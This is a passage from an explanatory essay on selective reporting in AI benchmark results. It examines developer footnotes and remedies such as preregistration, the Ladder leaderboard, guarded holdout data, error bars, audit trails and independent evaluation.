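Most of these choices appear in OpenAI's footnotes or Anthropic's system card, so the companies mostly did not conceal how they got their scores. Outsiders could not have compared the configurations without that disclosure. OpenAI also published results in which its model trailed competitors. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, behind Fable 5.1 (65.0%), Fable 5 (63.8%) and Opus 5 (63.6%).

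One of OpenAI's footnotes is a good example of disclosure. FrontierCode, a programming test, fails any solution that changes files outside the task. OpenAI told Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and excessive test files, and the footnote gives the full instruction. OpenAI says the wording resembles an instruction in its own coding product and that it did not optimise the prompt for the test. Anthropic had found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope edits, but reported its scores without one. Readers can see that Astra had help that Fable 5.1 did not, and anyone with access to the models can rerun the test with or without the instruction. Even with it, Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version of the test, slightly behind Fable 5 at 64.9%.

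The ARC-AGI-3 footnote is much less useful. In it, OpenAI discloses that it used its own harness, which changes two settings, but not that the other scores in the row come from a different one. It also leaves out Astra's 62.7%. Even someone who read all of OpenAI's page could not make a fair comparison, and many people didn't read that far. The Next Web, whose journalists follow AI for a living, admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness. Simon Willison, who missed Meta's small print about Llama 4, is also an expert.

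Some footnotes contradict the number they are attached to. OpenAI's table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5% on the recent ExploitBench tasks, against 39.0% for Astra. In the footnote, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an "artifact" of a 300-turn limit that customers would not face, and reports that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's score in the table, but a little over three times the one in the footnote. OpenAI gave Forlini a different reason for considering a return to 5.5%, which was that the higher score came from a reasoning level it did not sell for Sol. Either number is defensible, but OpenAI should not use the lower one in the table if it regards it as an artifact.

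A footnote is enough when it concerns a detail that would not change the main claim and either gives the alternative score or lets someone else produce it, as with the 23 missing SWE-bench problems. When a methodological choice moves a score by 37 points or decides which model comes first, both results belong in the table, where Anthropic put its partial and strict scores on OSWorld 2.0.

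## Tests of remedies

A footnote can describe the configuration behind a published score, but it rarely mentions those the developer tried and dropped. Some proposed remedies require evaluators to commit to a configuration before they see results. Others limit what a developer can learn from a test, require fuller reporting, or have someone other than the developer run it.

### Committing in advance

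Preregistration removes choices. If an evaluator has already named the prompt, the metric and the exclusion rules in a dated public record, readers can check whether the published result followed them. Vaccaro drafted a template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, which asks researchers to fix or disclose:

- the exact model version, the sampling settings, the limits on tokens, time and retries, and the access date if the model runs behind an online service
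- the full text of every prompt, including system prompts and worked examples
- how many prompts and which models they tried during piloting, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the result that would count as support
- the treatment of refused or malformed answers
- the version and prompt of any language model that grades the answers
- every model, prompt and setting in a planned robustness check, with a commitment to report them all

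Researchers who need flexibility can register a decision rule instead of a fixed setting, such as adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%. They can also explore freely, as long as they label the results as exploratory.

The evidence that preregistration works comes mainly from psychology, where some comparisons have found smaller effects and more null results in preregistered studies. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful or study different questions.

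The economist John Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that this makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying configurations until one works. Publishing the code, which others argue is enough, lets anyone rerun the final configuration but leaves out the failed ones.

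The more serious objection is that researchers can try many setups first and then preregister the one that scored best. Vaccaro's answer is to have researchers report their piloting history, so that a dishonest researcher would at least have to lie on the record. Searching before registering is a worse problem for benchmarks than for psychology experiments, because a developer who registers a lucky prompt will run it on the same questions again and get the same inflated score.

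### Waiting for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to a procedure before the model they will use exists. They develop the procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and take the result from the first eligible model released afterwards. The paper studies models used to label data for other studies, rather than models under evaluation.

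One test used two tasks with no effect to find. In one, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so none should be AI-generated. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day actually had fewer in about half the pairs.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Some configurations pushed towards the false result, for example by suggesting that polished writing is a sign of AI. Others changed only the sampling settings or presented ten items at once. The researchers counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration succeeded on the next model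 released. The first row below is a count from their published scores.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks among all usable model-configuration pairs | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Hacks that also worked on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Configurations that hacked the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Of those, configurations that hacked the first model after it | 0 | 1 |

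The last two rows come from Thomas and colleagues' preregistered test. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, when GPT-5.4 was the newest model in the study. Grok 4.20 came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks failed on it.

The diary result is weaker evidence of deliberate manipulation than it seems. On 100 pairs, random guessing would choose the second day at least 53% of the time in about 31% of attempts. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires 59%, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that. They chose the 53% threshold so that they could detect small shifts. But configurations that had just hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% rate across all configurations and models. Most of the diary hacks were therefore probably noise, and testing on a fresh set of diaries would also have shown this.

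In the review task, the configurations seem to have had more lasting effects, since hacks recurred at about twice the overall rate. Presenting ten reviews at once pushed three successive models from two companies over the threshold. The protocol still stopped 17 of 23 hacks (95% confidence interval 54% to 88%).

The protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks under cleverer ways of choosing the configuration, such as picking the one with the highest score on the latest model. When Thomas and colleagues limited the eligible models to those from a single company, it stopped at least half, although some of those samples were very small. They also added real effects to the diary data by resampling it. Measurements with the next model confirmed these effects about as often as a second measurement with the same model did, so the protocol did not noticeably hide true findings. The median wait for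 a new model was about ten days.

Four of the six models released after registration could be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations. A researcher who waited for new models without committing to a configuration in advance could therefore still have searched for one that worked and found it.

A researcher could also register many configurations privately and reveal only the one that worked. If each hack had an independent 27% chance of recurring, ten registrations would give a 96% chance that at least one would recur. Thomas and colleagues reply that registries already guard against this. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo.

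Developers cannot use the protocol directly to evaluate a new model, because they need results for that model and cannot substitute the next one. They could apply the same principle to the questions instead. AIME has new problems every year, so a developer could register its prompt, number of attempts and scoring rule before the next contest. Academics who claim that a new prompting or training method improves language models could follow the protocol more closely by registering the method and then testing it on the next suitable open-weight model.

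### Leaderboards that reveal less

A leaderboard operator who keeps the test answers secret can limit what developers learn from each submission. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* proposes showing a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. If the margin is 1 point and the displayed score is 70, a submission that scores 70.6 leaves the display at 70, and the developer cannot tell whether the change helped slightly or did harm. A submission that scores 71.4 raises the display to 71, because the leaderboard rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin.

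Small differences in score reveal the hidden answers. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) demonstrated an attack that Blum and Hardt had devised for contests with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random answers, reverses any set that scores below 50%, and combines the sets by majority vote. Each set is slightly better than chance on the leaderboard's items, so the combination is much better. On an ordinary leaderboard with 1,000 items, the attack raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions without any knowledge of the subject, but it failed against the Ladder.

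With *k* submissions and *n* test items, the error that such an attack can produce on an ordinary leaderboard grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), while the Ladder's worst-case error grows only as (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10 and the Ladder's worst-case error by about 1.26.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, with only a few changes in the top ten. The contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does not spoil a sound leaderboard, but not that it can fix one distorted by overfitting.

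The Ladder's main weakness is that it needs a lot of data. Zheng calculated that guaranteeing a precision of 10 points takes about 1,000 items, and guaranteeing 1 point takes about a million. Most language-model benchmarks have a few hundred or a few thousand items, and leading models are often about a point apart. The guarantee covers the worst possible attacker, so ordinary developers would probably do less damage. Blum and Hardt also proposed a version that replaces the fixed margin with a significance test, but Zheng found a way to attack it.

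The Ladder does not remove the winner's curse either. Blum and Hardt proved that, with *k* submissions and *n* test examples, no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than roughly √(log *k*/*n*), even if competitors fix all their submissions in advance. The Ladder prevents competitors from using its feedback to fit the hidden answers, but the best of many submissions will still owe part of its score to luck.

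*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a related method for checking many ideas against the same held-out data. The researcher works freely with one dataset, while software controls access to a second. When the researcher tests an idea, the software compares its results on the two datasets. If the results are close, the software returns the one from the first dataset, which the researcher already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the one from the second dataset with some random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of such cases.

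Dwork and colleagues tested their method of guarding held-out data on random data, where no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. The simulated researcher had 10,000 variables and two datasets of 10,000 items, one for training and one held out, and kept 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in both. With ordinary access to the held-out set, the resulting classifier scored over 63% on both datasets, because the researcher had used the held-out set to choose the variables and again to test them. Guarded access prevented this overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 variables informative, the researcher with guarded access still found a good classifier. They used looser settings than their proof requires, so the experiment shows that the method can work in practice but does not confirm the formal guarantee.

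A benchmark's operator could copy this design by publishing half the questions and keeping the rest hidden. Both methods require an operator to control every use of the hidden data, so neither can protect a benchmark whose questions and answers anyone can download.

### Ranges and error bars

Evaluators can also report a range of results instead of choosing one. A developer might run forty reasonable prompts and publish the median and spread, or publish results under several scoring rules, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can then see how much the results depend on the prompt or scoring rule, and the developer gains nothing from searching for the prompt that scores highest.

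An evaluator who tests a range of prompts and models still chooses which ones to include. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tests six models and reports only the three that "worked", making the selective report look like a robustness check. Thomas and colleagues make the same criticism of robustness tests in general. The remedy is to list in advance every prompt and model and the rule for combining the results.

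Error bars address a different problem, the noise in a single score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats evaluations as experiments and shows how to calculate the precision of their results. A score of 70% on 500 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 74%. When two models answer the same questions, the gap between them can be more precise than such intervals suggest, because an easy set of questions raises both scores. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.9 if the scores were independent.

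These intervals assume that nobody chose the score because it was high. If a developer tests 10 equally good variants with independent errors and publishes the best score, the usual 95% interval around it contains the true value only 78% of the time. This falls to 50% with 27 variants and 28% with 50 variants. A larger benchmark does not raise these percentages, because the inflation and the interval shrink at the same rate. Correlation between the variants reduces the problem but does not remove it.

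Standard checklists can fail to reveal selective reporting. The author checklist attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes questions about whether a paper reports error bars for its main claims, how the authors calculated them, and which sources of variation they cover, such as the random starting weights. A researcher could answer all of these questions correctly while reporting only the best of fifty scores.

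### Disclosure and audit trails

Readers would learn more from a published count of the variants or configurations tried than from a sensitivity curve. They would also need to know how similar the variants were and whether each was based on the results of the previous one.

Several new reporting standards call for this kind of information. Reuel and colleagues include a checklist that covers whether anyone evaluated earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and whether the reported scores came from a version different from the released one. An honest answer to the second question would have made clear the mismatch in Meta's Llama 4 announcement. The checklist also covers when the evaluators ran each test, who saw the results at each stage, and how they dealt with the risk that some results would go unpublished.

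*EvalCards* (2025) reviews the literature on poor evaluation reporting and proposes another standard format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its criteria include whether a report states which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent. A developer that set this threshold before running the test would have less room to reinterpret an unwelcome result. Some details of these tests could help an attacker, which gives developers a legitimate reason to withhold them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* argues that a common standard can help companies weigh that danger against the benefits of transparency.

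*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that leaderboards publish no score without an audit trail. The trail would explain how people reviewed the benchmark, which tasks they removed, what unstated requirements the tests impose and what the operator did about leaked answers. It would also state the remaining uncertainty and give a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

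Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped recommending it in February 2026 and suggested SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that suggestion in July after finding that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published these findings without labels for the individual tasks, so outsiders could not recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. Public labels would also have made it harder for a developer to drop only the faulty tasks that its own model had failed.

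Ganhotra wants the same audit trail for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for other companies' models and no information about how it had built or checked the test. An audit trail would help readers judge such a benchmark, but the one Ganhotra describes doesn't record how many times a developer ran the test. Readers would also need a log of runs to detect selective reporting.

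Laboratories already disclose some of this. The launch materials for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 included notes about possible memorisation of SWE-bench problems, and Anthropic's system cards list many excluded tasks. But Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings behind published scores and found that disclosure is far from routine. Arena still does not require developers to declare how many variants they tried.

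### Outside runs on one configuration

An independent institute can take most of the choices away from the developer by running every model itself, as Epoch AI and ARC Prize do. This prevents mismatched harnesses like those in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 row. It also prevents a company from leaving a weak result out of the table, as long as the institute publishes everything it runs.

The usual objection to testing every model with the same configuration is that it can suit some models better than others. ARC Prize's plan to also publish a result from the developer's preferred setup is the best answer so far.

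Testing every model with the same configuration does not remove selection that happened before release. If a developer used a public benchmark to choose among ten variants, and the institute then tests the chosen one on the same questions, much of the luck that helped it win will still inflate its score. The developer can also copy the institute's settings and practice the test in advance. An outside run is therefore much stronger evidence when the institute uses questions that the developer has never had access to.

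### Counts that nobody can check

Anyone can download a public benchmark, run it fifty times in private and claim to have run it only three times, leaving no trace that an outsider could find. This is the hardest objection to any remedy that relies on disclosure, including piloting histories, reporting standards and run logs. The evidence from medicine is not reassuring, since Chan and colleagues found unreported outcomes in the trial documents of every researcher who had told them there were none.

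Limits on submissions have the same weakness if developers can hide who they are. The Ladder keeps a separate record for each account, and Zheng showed that its error bound rises with the number of accounts. If a competitor opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder protects the leaderboard no better than an ordinary display of scores. Blum and Hardt assumed one account per competitor, which contest rules usually require. They also described a stricter version that compares each submission with the current entry in each place on the leaderboard, regardless of who submitted it, so it does not need this assumption.

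A developer can use cryptography to prove that an evaluation plan existed by a certain date without revealing the plan at the time. The developer publishes only the plan's hash, a short string that would change if anyone edited the plan. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can check it against the hash. Reuel and colleagues' checklist covers such methods, which suit companies that do not want to reveal an unreleased product. But a hash doesn't prove that the developer had not already run the test. A developer could also publish fifty hashes and later release only one plan. Readers could count the unreleased plans only if a public register listed every hash under the developer's name.

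A declared count has some value even if nobody can verify it. At present, a developer that tried fifty configurations can leave that out without saying anything false. If it had to state a number, hiding the other runs would require a lie that employees would know about and a leaked document could expose. The risk of exposure might deter a large company more than a small team, where fewer people would know.

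The remedies that best withstand this objection work without a count of private runs. If the test questions are written after the developer has fixed its model and configuration, the developer cannot have chosen either one for its lucky results on those questions, however many private runs it made. A labelling procedure that researchers register before the next model comes out gives the same protection. Private test sets offer similar protection until developers have learned too much from repeated scores.

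New questions are expensive. They may also be harder than the old ones, so scores on them are best used to compare models given the same test. New questions don't help if the developer can see the result before deciding whether to release it. A developer with ten variants could submit each one to a fresh test and publish only the best score, which the winner's curse would again inflate. To prevent that, someone else has to run the test and commit beforehand to publishing the result.
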